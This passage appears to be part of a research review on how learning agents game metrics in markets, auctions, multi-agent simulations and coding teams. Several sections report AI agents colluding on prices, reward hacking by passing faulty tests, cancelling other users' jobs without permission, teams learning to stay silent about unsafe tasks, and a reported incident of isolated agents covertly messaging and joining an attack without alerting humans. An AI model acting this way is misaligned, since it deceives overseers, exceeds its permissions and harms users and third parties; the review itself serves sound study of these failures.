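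Neither law is clearly aimed at two sellers who each buy a different pricing tool and never exchange private data. The sellers in the experiments by Fish and colleagues and by Lee reached high prices this way, knowing nothing about each other except their prices. Fish and colleagues also asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude, and it answered that it wouldn't. A merchant could get the same answer and end up charging collusive prices in good faith. Daniel Glad, a criminal enforcement official at the US Department of Justice, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But even a company that fully understood its model might find no agreement to report.

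Extending the law to agreements reached by algorithms would help only if investigators could recognise such agreements. This is harder in cases like Lee's, where the seller whose algorithm kept prices high gained less than its followers, which did nothing except charge slightly less than it did. Brown and MacKay's shops are harder still to prosecute, because each would charge the same price even if it were certain that its rival would never punish it.

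Regulators could instead restrict what algorithms may observe or how they may respond, without having to prove intent. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found in simulated markets that outside enforcement reduced collusion between language models, while telling the models not to collude did not. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. Such instructions may work for some models and not for others, so a regulator would have to check prices as well as prompts.

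## Advertisers who bid through software agents

When someone opens a web page, advertisers often compete for the ad space on it in an auction that takes a fraction of a second. The metric is the bid, and the goal is to give the space to the advertiser that values it most. Advertisers game the metric when they profit by bidding more or less than the space is worth to them. Since the 1960s, economists have known how to write auction rules under which no bidder gains by doing this alone. Their proofs assume that bidders want profit and know how to pursue it, but most bids now come from software. *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* (2023) cites a 2020 estimate that automated bidding handled more than 80% of online advertising traffic.

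### Why honesty pays in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a slot is worth $v$ to an advertiser and the highest rival bid is $p$. Winning earns the advertiser $v - p$ and losing earns nothing, so it wants to win when $p$ is below $v$ and lose when $p$ is above $v$, which it can do by bidding $v$. Bidding more than $v$ changes the result only when $p$ lies between $v$ and the bid, and the advertiser then pays more than the slot is worth. Bidding less than $v$ changes the result only when $p$ lies between the bid and $v$, and the advertiser then misses a profitable purchase.

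Honest bidding is therefore a best response whatever the rivals do. A mechanism, which is a set of rules that turns reports into outcomes and payments, is called truthful if it has this property. If the slot is worth 10 to one advertiser and 6 to another, and both bid honestly, the first wins and pays 6. The first advertiser's decision is as simple as whether to buy from a shop that charges 6. Rivals affect the price an advertiser pays but not its best bid, so it can behave as it would in the single-agent baseline.

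In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. An advertiser that bids its full value earns nothing, so it has to guess how far below that value it can bid and still win. If the first advertiser expects weak competition and bids 5, it loses to the second advertiser's bid of 5.50. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* that such mistakes don't occur in equilibrium when all bidders draw their values from the same distribution. When bidders differ, the worst equilibrium can lose up to 37% of the achievable value, or up to 13.5% if their values are independent. The price of anarchy measures this loss by comparing the worst equilibrium with the best possible allocation.

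### Several slots, and bidders who coordinate

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to several items by charging each winner for the harm its presence does to the others. Suppose a page has two slots that get 100 and 80 clicks, and a click is worth 10, 6 and 4 to three advertisers. The first gets the top slot and the second gets the lower one. Without the first advertiser, the second would gain 20 clicks worth 6 each and the third would gain 80 clicks worth 4 each. The first therefore pays 120 + 320 = 440 and makes a profit of 560.

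Search engines have mostly used a simpler rule, the generalised second-price auction, in which each winner pays the next-highest bid for each click. In the same example, honest bidding earns the first advertiser 100 × (10 − 6) = 400. If it bids 5 instead, it drops to the lower slot but earns 80 × (10 − 4) = 480, so the rule is not truthful.

VCG protects against a single dishonest bidder but not against two who coordinate. Suppose a car maker values both slots on a page at 10 and has no use for just one, while two shops each value one slot at 2. If everyone bids honestly, the car maker wins and pays 4. If both shops bid 10, they win and each pays nothing, because the total reported value to the other bidders is 10 whether or not that shop takes part. A shop that tried this alone would pay 8 for a slot worth 2 to it. VCG also requires bidders to trust the auctioneer to calculate payments honestly,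 and Trivedi and colleagues count this need for trust as a point in favour of first-price auctions.

Without payments, truthful rules are much harder to find. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a rule can select any of three or more outcomes, doesn't use chance, and lets people rank the outcomes in any order, it is truthful only if one person decides. Under any ordinary voting system, a voter will therefore sometimes do better by abandoning a favourite who can't win. Truthful rules exist for narrower problems, such as assigning school places when each pupil cares only about their own place.

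### Owners who mislead their own software

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies advertisers who each tell a software agent what a slot is worth and let it bid in a long series of auctions. Like some of the forecasters, the agents use no-regret methods, so over many auctions they do about as well as the best fixed bid would have, or better. The main method studied, multiplicative weights, starts with equal weight on every bid and gradually shifts weight to the bids that would have earned more.

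In a second-price auction where the slot is worth 1 to one owner and 0.5 to the other, the second owner's agent soon loses every time. Every bid then earns it nothing, so it stops learning and keeps bidding at random between 0 and 0.5. The first owner's agent pays about 0.27 on average, although the price would be 0.5 if both agents bid honestly.

This gives owners a reason to lie to their own agents. Suppose the slot is worth 0.4 to one owner and 0.5 to a rival. If the first owner is honest, its agent loses. If the owner instead tells the agent that the slot is worth 1, the agent wins and pays about 0.27 on average, so the slot goes to the advertiser that values it less. The lie is profitable only because it changes what the rival's agent learns, and it would cost the owner 0.1 per auction against a rival that always bid 0.5.

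Overstating a slot's value can backfire if the rival does it too. An owner that declares a very high value pays about half of what its rival declares, so it loses money if the rival declares more than twice what the slot is worth to the first owner. Kolumbus and Nisan find many possible equilibria between the owners and no natural way to predict which will occur. They also cite research showing that agents learn to bid honestly if they all start with a long period of random bidding.

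A losing agent's indifference also makes it cheap to bribe. Suppose a slot in a second-price auction is worth 10 to one advertiser and 6 to another. If both bid honestly, the second loses and earns nothing, so a tiny payment is enough to get its agent to bid zero. This saves the first advertiser the 6 it would have paid for the slot. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that second-price auctions between regret-minimising agents are not stable when owners can make such payments.

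First-price auctions do better in this setting. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two agents from a broad class of no-regret methods settle into a stable pattern, the one with the higher value nearly always wins and pays about the lower value. The agents' owners then face the same prices as in a second-price auction with honest bidders, so they have no reason to lie to their agents about their values.

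The guarantee doesn't cover every no-regret method. Suppose a slot is worth 1 to each of two agents, and they bid the same amount in each auction, with 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally likely. Each wins half the time and earns 0.271 on average. No fixed bid would have earned more than about 0.27, so neither agent has any regret, although the average price is only 0.46.

Owners also have a reason to lie when a first-price auction sells two slots. In an example where the lower slot gets half as many clicks and both owners value a click at 1, one owner declares the highest value allowed and the other declares 0.54. The auctioneer then gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% if both are honest, and the owners keep the other 89%. Each owner would rather be the one that exaggerates, but if both do, both lose money.

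### Why some first-price bids stay low

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, seem to find the opposite. They had pairs of Q-learning algorithms compete for a slot worth 1 to both, with bids in steps of 0.05 up to 0.95. Over 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, average revenue was 0.95 in the second-price auction and 0.24 in the first-price auction. Unlike the Q-learning sellers that punished price cuts, these algorithms kept no record of previous bids, so they could not learn to retaliate.

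Suppose both agents bid 0.30, which earns each of them 0.35 on average. One discovers that 0.35 wins every time and earns 0.65. The other starts losing and tries different bids until it also reaches 0.35. Each now earns only 0.325 on average, and both still have a higher estimate of what 0.30 earns from earlier auctions, so they drift back down. In a second-price auction, a winner gains nothing by lowering its bid to just above its rival's, so bids don't face this downward pressure.

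The low bids disappeared when the auctioneer told bidders the lowest bid that would have won. The algorithms could then work out what every bid would have earned, and so that a bid of 0.30 now loses to one of 0.35. Their bids rose to nearly competitive levels. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its advertising exchange from second-price to first-price auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that more sophisticated algorithms might use the same information to collude. Adding a third bidder also made low bids harder to sustain, but the low bids returned when the algorithms placed more weight on future profits.

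The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kolumbus and Nisan's agents know what every bid would have earned, as do Q-learners that see the winning bid, and both kinds compete in a single-slot first-price auction. In Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price auction, prices fell because one agent had a lower value and always lost. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave both bidders the same value and left open the case of unequal values. The better auction format therefore seems to depend on what the software can observe and how much the advertisers differ.

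*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) objects that the evidence against first-price auctions comes entirely from Q-learning. The main bidding systems on large platforms spread a fixed budget over many auctions, which is a different problem. If the low bids occur only with Q-learning, they are a poor reason to choose one auction format over another.

### Software that spends up to a target

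Many advertisers now give the platform a goal instead of bids, such as getting as many sales as possible at an average cost of no more than 20 each. The platform's software, called an autobidder, turns this goal into a bid for each search. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) calls the autobidder a value maximiser, because cost affects its bids only through the target or a budget. The bidder in standard auction theory is a utility maximiser, which maximises value minus payments.

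*Autobidding with Constraints* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, 2019) shows that in a truthful auction, an autobidder facing fixed rival bids does best by multiplying all its values by the same number, which it raises until it reaches its target. The paper also shows how bad the outcome can be when every advertiser does this. The table adapts its example to two advertisers, A and B. Each advertiser's autobidder must not spend more in total than the value it gets.

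| | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 11 | 90 |
| Value to B | 100 | 0 |
| A's bid | 121 | 990 |
| B's bid | 100 | 0 |
| Result of a second-price auction | A wins and pays 100 | A wins and pays 0 |

A pays 100 and gets a value of 101, which meets its target. B could win the first search only by paying 121, but that search is worth 100 to B, so winning it would break B's target. The total value is 101, but it would have been 190 if B had won the first search. If the two searches were worth 1.01 and 99 to A, the total would be 100.01 out of a possible 199.

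A's average return meets its target, but its software paid 100 for a search worth 11 to A. The target is a proxy for profitable advertising, and the software reached it by offsetting this loss with a bargain on another search. A lone autobidder facing the same prices would make the same purchase, but only its owner would lose money. In the auction, the purchase also takes the search away from an advertiser that values it nine times as much.

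The loss can't exceed half of the best possible value. When the wrong advertiser wins a search, the right one has bid at least its value, so the winner pays at least that value. The right advertisers' total value for these searches is therefore no more than total spending, which the targets keep at or below the total value obtained, $V$. The best allocation gets at most $V$ from the searches that went to the right advertiser and at most $V$ from the rest, so at most $2V$ in all. The full theorem allows for budgets and several targets at once, and it measures value by liquid welfare, the most that advertisers could pay within their limits.

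Mixing types of bidder makes the worst case slightly worse. When all bidders are value maximisers with return targets, first-price auctions achieve at least half of the best possible liquid welfare. If some bidders are utility maximisers, the guarantee falls to about 46%, according to Aggarwal and colleagues' survey. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (2025) confirms that this bound is tight and extends the analysis to bidders that differ in their targets and in how much they care about payments.

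The software may also fail to reach an equilibrium. The survey describes a case in which three autobidders cycle forever, and another in which two can settle on either of two outcomes depending on where they start. Even if their bids never settle, autobidders that adjust gradually to their budgets in second-price auctions still obtain at least half the best possible liquid welfare on average.

Advertisers can also choose their instructions strategically, as the owners of no-regret agents did. In *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) find that a pure equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible liquid welfare if advertisers can declare budgets. If they can declare only a value per click or a return target, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

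### What platforms can change

Google moved to first-price auctions in 2019, and Twitter did so for mobile apps in 2020. A first-price auction fixes the problem in the example if autobidders with return targets must each multiply all their values by a single number. Each then pays that multiple of the value it gets, so the number can't exceed 1, and the advertiser with the highest value wins. The problem returns if the software can choose each bid separately, because A could then bid almost nothing for the second search and just over 100 for the first. Forcing autobidders to use one multiplier can also do more harm than good when they have budgets as well as targets.

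A platform that can estimate values can also set minimum prices. If it charges A at least 72 for the second search, which is 80% of its value to A, then A can spend at most another 29 on the first search and B wins it. If the platform's estimates always lie between 80% and 100% of the true values, minimum prices raise the general guarantee in a second-price auction from 50% to 83%. Also boosting each bid, based on the same estimates, raises the guarantee to 90%. Both figures follow from formulas in the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues. The advertisers then have to rely on the platform for the estimates as well as the auction.

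### Language models as bidders

Language models can bid badly even when bidding their true value is the best strategy. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested four models in second-price auctions with three bidders and values from 0 to 49. The study compared sealed bids with an ascending clock, in which the price rises and each bidder decides when to leave. Both versions have the same winner and price if everyone plays their best strategy. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value.

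| Model | Sealed bids | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

The models' most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a truthful one like this. A short explanation that the bid determines whether you win, but not what you pay, cut the average error in sealed bids from 3.20 to 1.95. Prompting the models to consider their opponents raised the error from 3.16 to 3.93. Rivals' plans don't change the best bid in a truthful auction, so reasoning about them could only lead the models away from it.

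More capable models left little room for improvement. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, found that GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as theory predicts, while most of the other models they tested bid too low in second-price auctions, where people tend to bid too high. The choice of model can matter even among small models. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a Llama 4 model whose item was worth 90 bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while a Llama 3.1 model did so only once.

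Shah and colleagues also tested when language models bid in a marketplace like eBay. The models placed 63% of the decisive bids in the last period when the auction ended at a fixed time. That fell to 7% when a late bid extended the auction, which removed most of the reason to wait.

The second-price tests measured whether bidders understood the rules, but did not let them collude by talking to one another. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) let language models act as both buyers and sellers, and found that sellers colluded significantly more when they could exchange messages. Mixing different models in a group did not always make collusion less likely.

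Trivedi and colleagues consider a newer market, in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt and then earn a reward for the quality of the answer. They argue that a first-price auction can work well here because many models have similar abilities. If at least two bidders always value the prompt at a share $\alpha$ or more of the average best value, an equilibrium obtains at least

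$$1 - \frac{1}{e} + \frac{\alpha}{e}$$

of the best possible value. With $\alpha$ at one half, the guarantee rises from 63% to 82%. If the condition holds for only 90% of prompts, having more strong bidders helps. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, two give no improvement on 63%, while four guarantee 74% and sixteen guarantee 84%. A platform can strengthen competition by entering its own model, which acts like a minimum price.

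In simulations based on records of how well different models answered prompts, the losses were often much smaller than the worst case. The theory assumes that bidders act independently and that users or automatic checks score the answers honestly. An agent that can game the score has a reason to bid more than its answer is worth to the user, and even a truthful auction would then select it.

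## Learning agents in shared simulated worlds

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in the same simulated world at the same time. Advertisers and sellers mostly compete by choosing a bid or a price, but these agents can also move around, block a path or remove a rival. This gives them more ways to raise their reward, including some that nobody planned. Researchers can watch gaming develop from the start of training, then repeat the process with more agents or different ones.

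Each agent's learning makes the others' task harder. Suppose two warehouse robots are learning routes, and the first finds an aisle it can cross in one minute. Once the second robot starts using the same aisle, they get in each other's way and crossing takes three. The first robot's estimate is now wrong, although the robot has done nothing differently. Researchers call an environment that changes in this way non-stationary. Learning may then cycle or become chaotic, as it did for some of the forecasters.

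Freezing every agent except one would make the environment stationary again, but the remaining agent may learn only to beat those particular opponents. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a soccer simulation in which an agent trained against a frozen opponent beat it but played poorly against the simulation's built-in bot.

### A lake with three crews

Many of these experiments use a social dilemma like the one that led both restaurants to buy fake reviews. Suppose three fishing crews share a lake that holds 30 tonnes of fish. In the first season, each crew can catch 10 tonnes or wait. Any fish left double in tonnage by the second season, when the crews catch all of them and split the catch equally. Each crew's metric is its own catch, and the goal is to get as much food as possible from the lake. The table shows one crew's total catch in tonnes.

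| Other crews that fish early | This crew fishes early | This crew waits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 20 |
| One | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Both | 10 | 6.7 |

Each crew always does better by fishing early. Every extra tonne it catches early removes two tonnes from the second season, but it bears only a third of that loss. All three therefore fish early and get 10 tonnes each, when they could have had 20 by waiting. A crew with the lake to itself would bear the whole loss, so it would wait and catch 60 tonnes.

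### Apples and wolves

In the lake example, selfishness is a single decision. In practice, agents also have to learn how to be selfish or how to cooperate, and one may be harder than the other. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, study games in which cooperation and selfishness are strategies made up of many moves. Let $R$ be what each of two players earns when both cooperate and $P$ what each earns when both are selfish. If only one is selfish, it earns $T$ and the cooperator earns $S$. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

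$$R > P,\quad R > S,\quad 2R > T+S,\quad\text{and}\quad T > R \ \text{ or } \ P > S$$

The last condition means a player has a reason to be selfish, either greed ($T > R$) or fear of exploitation ($P > S$).

In the game Gathering, two players earn 1 point for each apple they collect, and apples grow back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns nothing directly. After 40 million steps of training, players fired often when apples were scarce or when removal lasted a long time, and less when apples were plentiful. A lone player would have no use for the beam, so the aggression comes entirely from having a rival.

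In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and both earn more if they are close together when one of them catches it. The wolves hunted together more when this bonus was larger.

Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' neural networks and how patient the agents were. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. In each game, the larger network was better at learning the harder strategy, since aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. More patient agents were more selfish in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival brings a benefit only later, when there are more apples to collect. Among sellers, by contrast, patience helps sustain cooperation on high prices.

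Leibo and colleagues calculated the payoffs from the learned strategies and found that both games were often prisoner's dilemmas. No one could therefore have predicted from the payoffs alone that larger networks would have opposite effects in the two games.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three hiders against teams of one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, hiders earned 1 if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 otherwise, while seekers earned the opposite. Hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move. Nobody rewarded the agents for using objects, but each side's success gave the other a reason to try something new:

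- At first, seekers chased and hiders ran away.
- After about 25 million games, hiders built forts from boxes and locked the boxes in place.
- About 75 million games later, seekers used ramps to climb in.
- After another 10 million, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
- After 380 million games in total, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto it and rode it to the fort.
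- Hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building a fort.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last, but agents then learned to ride boxes. They could do this because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. Agents also found other flaws in the simulator. For example, hiders sometimes fled the play area while shielding themselves with boxes.

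In a variant of the game, seekers earned points for collecting food and hiders lost the same number. The hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move, and trapped them there with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

A hider with no seeker would earn the full reward without doing anything, and a seeker whose opponents never learned to build forts would only need to chase them. Riding a box helps only against hiders who have built a fort and locked the ramps, and hiders learned to lock the ramps because seekers had used them. But the simulator flaw that allows box riding was there from the start, and a single agent might have found it if someone had rewarded it for getting into such a fort.

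The six stages depended more on opponents than on teammates, since all six also appeared with one hider and one seeker, as long as the world had randomly placed walls. Without walls, one-on-one games reached at most two stages.

Baker and colleagues also trained agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. OpenAI describes these agents as moving objects around with no apparent purpose. They moved objects less when the reward took more of the world into account. But this comparison both removed the opponents and changed the reward. A closer test of the single-agent baseline would be to train a seeker with the usual reward against hiders whose learning was frozen at each stage.

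### Who gets the credit

Agents rewarded as a team may each leave the work to the others, which is called free riding. This can happen even though a shared reward seems a natural way to stop agents from working against each other. Suppose four agents split a reward of 10 equally when a job is done, and whoever does the job loses 3. The team would gain 7 overall, but the agent that did the job would lose 0.5, because its share of the reward is only 2.5. Each agent therefore leaves the job to the others. A lone agent would do the job, because it would keep the whole gain of 7.

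AI researchers often give every agent the whole team's reward instead of a share. Each agent then has a reason to do what is best for the team, but may struggle to learn what that is. If ten agents make independent contributions that vary equally, each agent's own contribution explains a tenth of the variation in the reward it sees. Working out which agent deserves credit for a result is called the credit assignment problem. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) note that training on the group's reward can produce "lazy" agents, and that as the group grows, agents have more trouble telling which rewards they earned.

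Individual credit makes the signal clearer but changes how agents can game it. In Cleanup, one of the games Hughes and colleagues used, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river nearby. If agents earn credit for the apples they pick, everyone prefers to stay in the orchard while others clean. A more careful rule would credit each agent with how much the team's result would fall without it. But if two agents are cleaning and one would be enough, removing either changes nothing, so neither gets credit and both may stop.

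A credit rule can also reward bad work that passes a check. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) describes an experiment in which 100 AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. Credit went to the first submission that an automatic checker accepted, and some submissions were fraudulent.

### Envy, guilt and altruism

Designers can also change what agents care about. Hughes and colleagues gave some agents a dislike of unequal rewards. If agent $i$ earns $r_i$ in a group of $N$, its utility is

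$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

The second term is a simple model of envy, which lowers an agent's utility when others earn more than it does. The third is a model of guilt, which lowers the agent's utility when it earns more than others. In the simulations, the agents compared running totals of recent rewards.

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in Cleanup and in Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly as agents pick those nearby, and never grow back in an area that has been picked bare. In both games, an agent could fine another 50 points by giving up 1 point of its own. Selfish agents failed to cooperate in either game. Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two agents in a group would regularly clean the river, but helped only a little in Harvest. Envy made no difference in Cleanup, but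 in Harvest a single envious agent could stop overpicking by fining the others, although the fines used up much of what the group gained.

Guilt worked only if most of the group had it, as the lake example shows. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 0.5. If the other two crews wait, a guilty crew that fishes early catches 23.3 tonnes but feels 5 tonnes' worth of guilt, so it prefers to wait and get 20. If one of the others is selfish and fishes early, the guilty crew has only one crew to feel guilty about. Fishing early is then worth 14.2 tonnes to it and waiting 13.3, so it fishes early too, as does the other guilty crew.

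In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) asked whether a population does better if its members have different preferences. They described each agent's preference as an angle. An agent at 0° prefers to be the only one earning reward, an agent at 45° prefers that everyone earn the same, and an agent at 90° prefers that only the others earn. They trained populations of 30 agents, playing five at a time, in Cleanup and a version of Harvest. Their equality score is 1 if everyone earns the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

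| Population | Harvest, total reward | Harvest, equality | Cleanup, total reward | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

Populations of pure altruists earned a lot, but unequally. Most of the altruists served the others, while a few specialised in collecting the rewards. The median agent earned more on average in mixed populations than in uniform ones (27.8 compared with 15.8 in Harvest, and 14.4 compared with 4.2 in Cleanup).

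McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, but their evidence is weaker than it appears from these figures. The best mixed populations averaged 75°, but the researchers didn't train a uniform population at 75° for comparison. They tested both mixed and uniform populations only at an average of 45°, where mixing made little difference to the total. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of preferences was associated with a slightly higher median reward in Harvest when the average was high, but had no clear effect in Cleanup. Much of the benefit may therefore come from agents that are generous without being entirely selfless.

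### Teams that learn to stay silent

A shared reward can also teach a team to hide unsafe work. In Casheekar and Tangirala's model, a team earns a reward for each completed task, safe or not. Each task has $k$ witnesses, and any of them can stop it by reporting it, which costs the whole team the reward. To make reporting worthwhile, an auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe work. Suppose all the agents share one neural network, so each stays silent with the same probability $p$, but they decide independently. If the tasks are worth $B$ in total and universal silence would cost the team $D$, mostly in fines, the expected reward is

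$$J(p) = Bp^k - Dp$$

In the paper's example, $B$ is 1, $D$ is 1.5 and $k$ is 4. Always reporting is better for the team than always staying silent, with a reward of 0 rather than −0.5. But if a silent team starts reporting 1% of the time, any one of the four witnesses can stop a task, so the team loses almost 4% of its reward from tasks while avoiding only 1% of the penalty for silence. Its total reward falls by about 0.024, and further training pushes it back to silence. Reporting more often raises the reward only once the probability of silence, $p$, is below about 0.72. With a single witness ($k = 1$), the reward rises from the first report.

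When the witnesses have separate networks, one can learn to report before the others. Suppose the auditor arranges the fines so that one witness loses 1.2 by staying silent and the other three lose 0.1 each. The first witness learns to report, because its silence can earn the team at most 1. Once it reports, the tasks stop whether or not the others stay silent, so their silence brings only fines and they learn to report too. If the same total loss of 1.5 were split equally, no witness would have enough reason to report first.

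Casheekar and Tangirala tested this with 64 agents and 128 tasks, using small networks that had already learned to stay silent. The table compares four arrangements with the same audits. A run counts as a recovery if the team completed less than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones.

| Arrangement | Unsafe tasks completed | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| One network, independent choices | 99.99% | 0 of 48 |
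| Several networks, agents grouped at random | 84.8% | 0 of 48 |
| Several networks, no two witnesses of a task in the same one | 51.2% | 9 of 48 |
| One network, all agents make the same choice | Under 0.01% | 48 of 48 |

Separating witnesses helped, but most runs still didn't recover. When every agent had its own network, 71% of unsafe tasks were still completed, so more separation was not better. The audits were designed for the groups in the third row, and most individual agents were never audited. With eight times as many audits, even the single network with independent choices recovered in 35 of 48 runs.

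The approach in the last row removes the problem completely, because a team that always acts together can't get stuck with only a few agents reporting. But this works only when all the agents should do the same thing, and most teams need to divide their work. Alternatively, the auditor could fine silent witnesses only when an unsafe task goes ahead. Casheekar and Tangirala show that this removes the trap in an example with two witnesses.

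### One agent each, or one for everyone

Most of the agents so far started with no skills and learned from rewards in a single game. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested whether language models, which already have many skills, can share resources on behalf of different people. *Worse Together* compared a single coordinator agent that served everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The four settings were a shared computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline, a fully booked clinic with urgent patients, and group orders and bookings. The table shows three of them, with scores as a percentage of the best possible result.

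| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator was about twice as likely as a team to honour a particular request, such as a request to order someone only a side dish.

The reasons varied. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. This looks like free riding, but the agents had no training on a team reward and may have failed to work out who should act. With group orders, agents often placed the order before reading their messages. The request had been sent to the ordering agent in at least 94% of cases but had reached its working context in only 47% to 67%.

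Agents based on GPT and Qwen models also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did this about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. As in Gathering, agents interfered with each other over a scarce resource, but here the group usually scored higher in runs with interference. An agent that cancels a less important job may help the group while failing the person who wanted it done.

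Different fixes worked in different settings. On the computing budget, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when a team lead told the others to prioritise valuable jobs. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the original coordinator's 84%. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed. The request was honoured in 46% of reruns with no changes, and in 73% when checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages.

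The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conflicting interests, because a coordinator also sees every request, while a team has to pass them on. In the clinic, teams of three of the five models came much closer to their coordinators when each patient gave all the relevant information in one call. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving every agent in a team all the requests from the start.

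### From toy worlds to language models

The incentives in these simple games also exist in larger systems. An agent acting alone has no rival to remove, and similar agents can get in each other's way even when none of them is selfish. In the 2026 study *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, nine language model agents with identical instructions each chose between two services, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. In all 24 runs of one test with the model Haiku, every agent chose the larger service, so the group completed six jobs instead of eight. If each agent had chosen at random, with a 75% chance of picking the larger service, the group would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

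The strategies that agents learn are much less likely to carry over. Removing the walls cut hide-and-seek from six stages to two when each team had one player, and larger networks made agents more aggressive in one game and less aggressive in another. Agents can also become too used to their training partners. Hawili and colleagues describe a cooking game in which agents trained together used only one of two pots and worked worse with humans, who used both. In their own game, which has five kinds of fighters with different abilities, trained agents still cooperated poorly with unfamiliar teammates in 2026.

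The reporting game shows one way a team can learn to stay silent, but agents may stay silent for other reasons. Casheekar and Tangirala recount that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed transcripts and found no agent in them that had tried to alert a human. Those agents had separate tasks and no team reward, so changing how a team shares its rewards would not have removed the cause of their silence.

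## Language-model agents working in coding teams

Developers increasingly run several language-model agents on one software project, where the agents read and build on each other's code. The metric is usually a set of automatic tests, and the goal is a program that works. An agent games the metric by passing the tests without solving the problem, which AI researchers call reward hacking. In most of the earlier cases, other agents changed how much an agent gained from a strategy. Here, a cheat that passes a test works equally well whether or not other agents cheat, but an agent can learn how to cheat from another agent's code and may conclude that cheating is allowed.

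### A colleague's accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests or writing code to fit them, and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit code that failed or report the faulty test.

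Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put the same model in teams of 4 and 16 that kept a record of each member's code from the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

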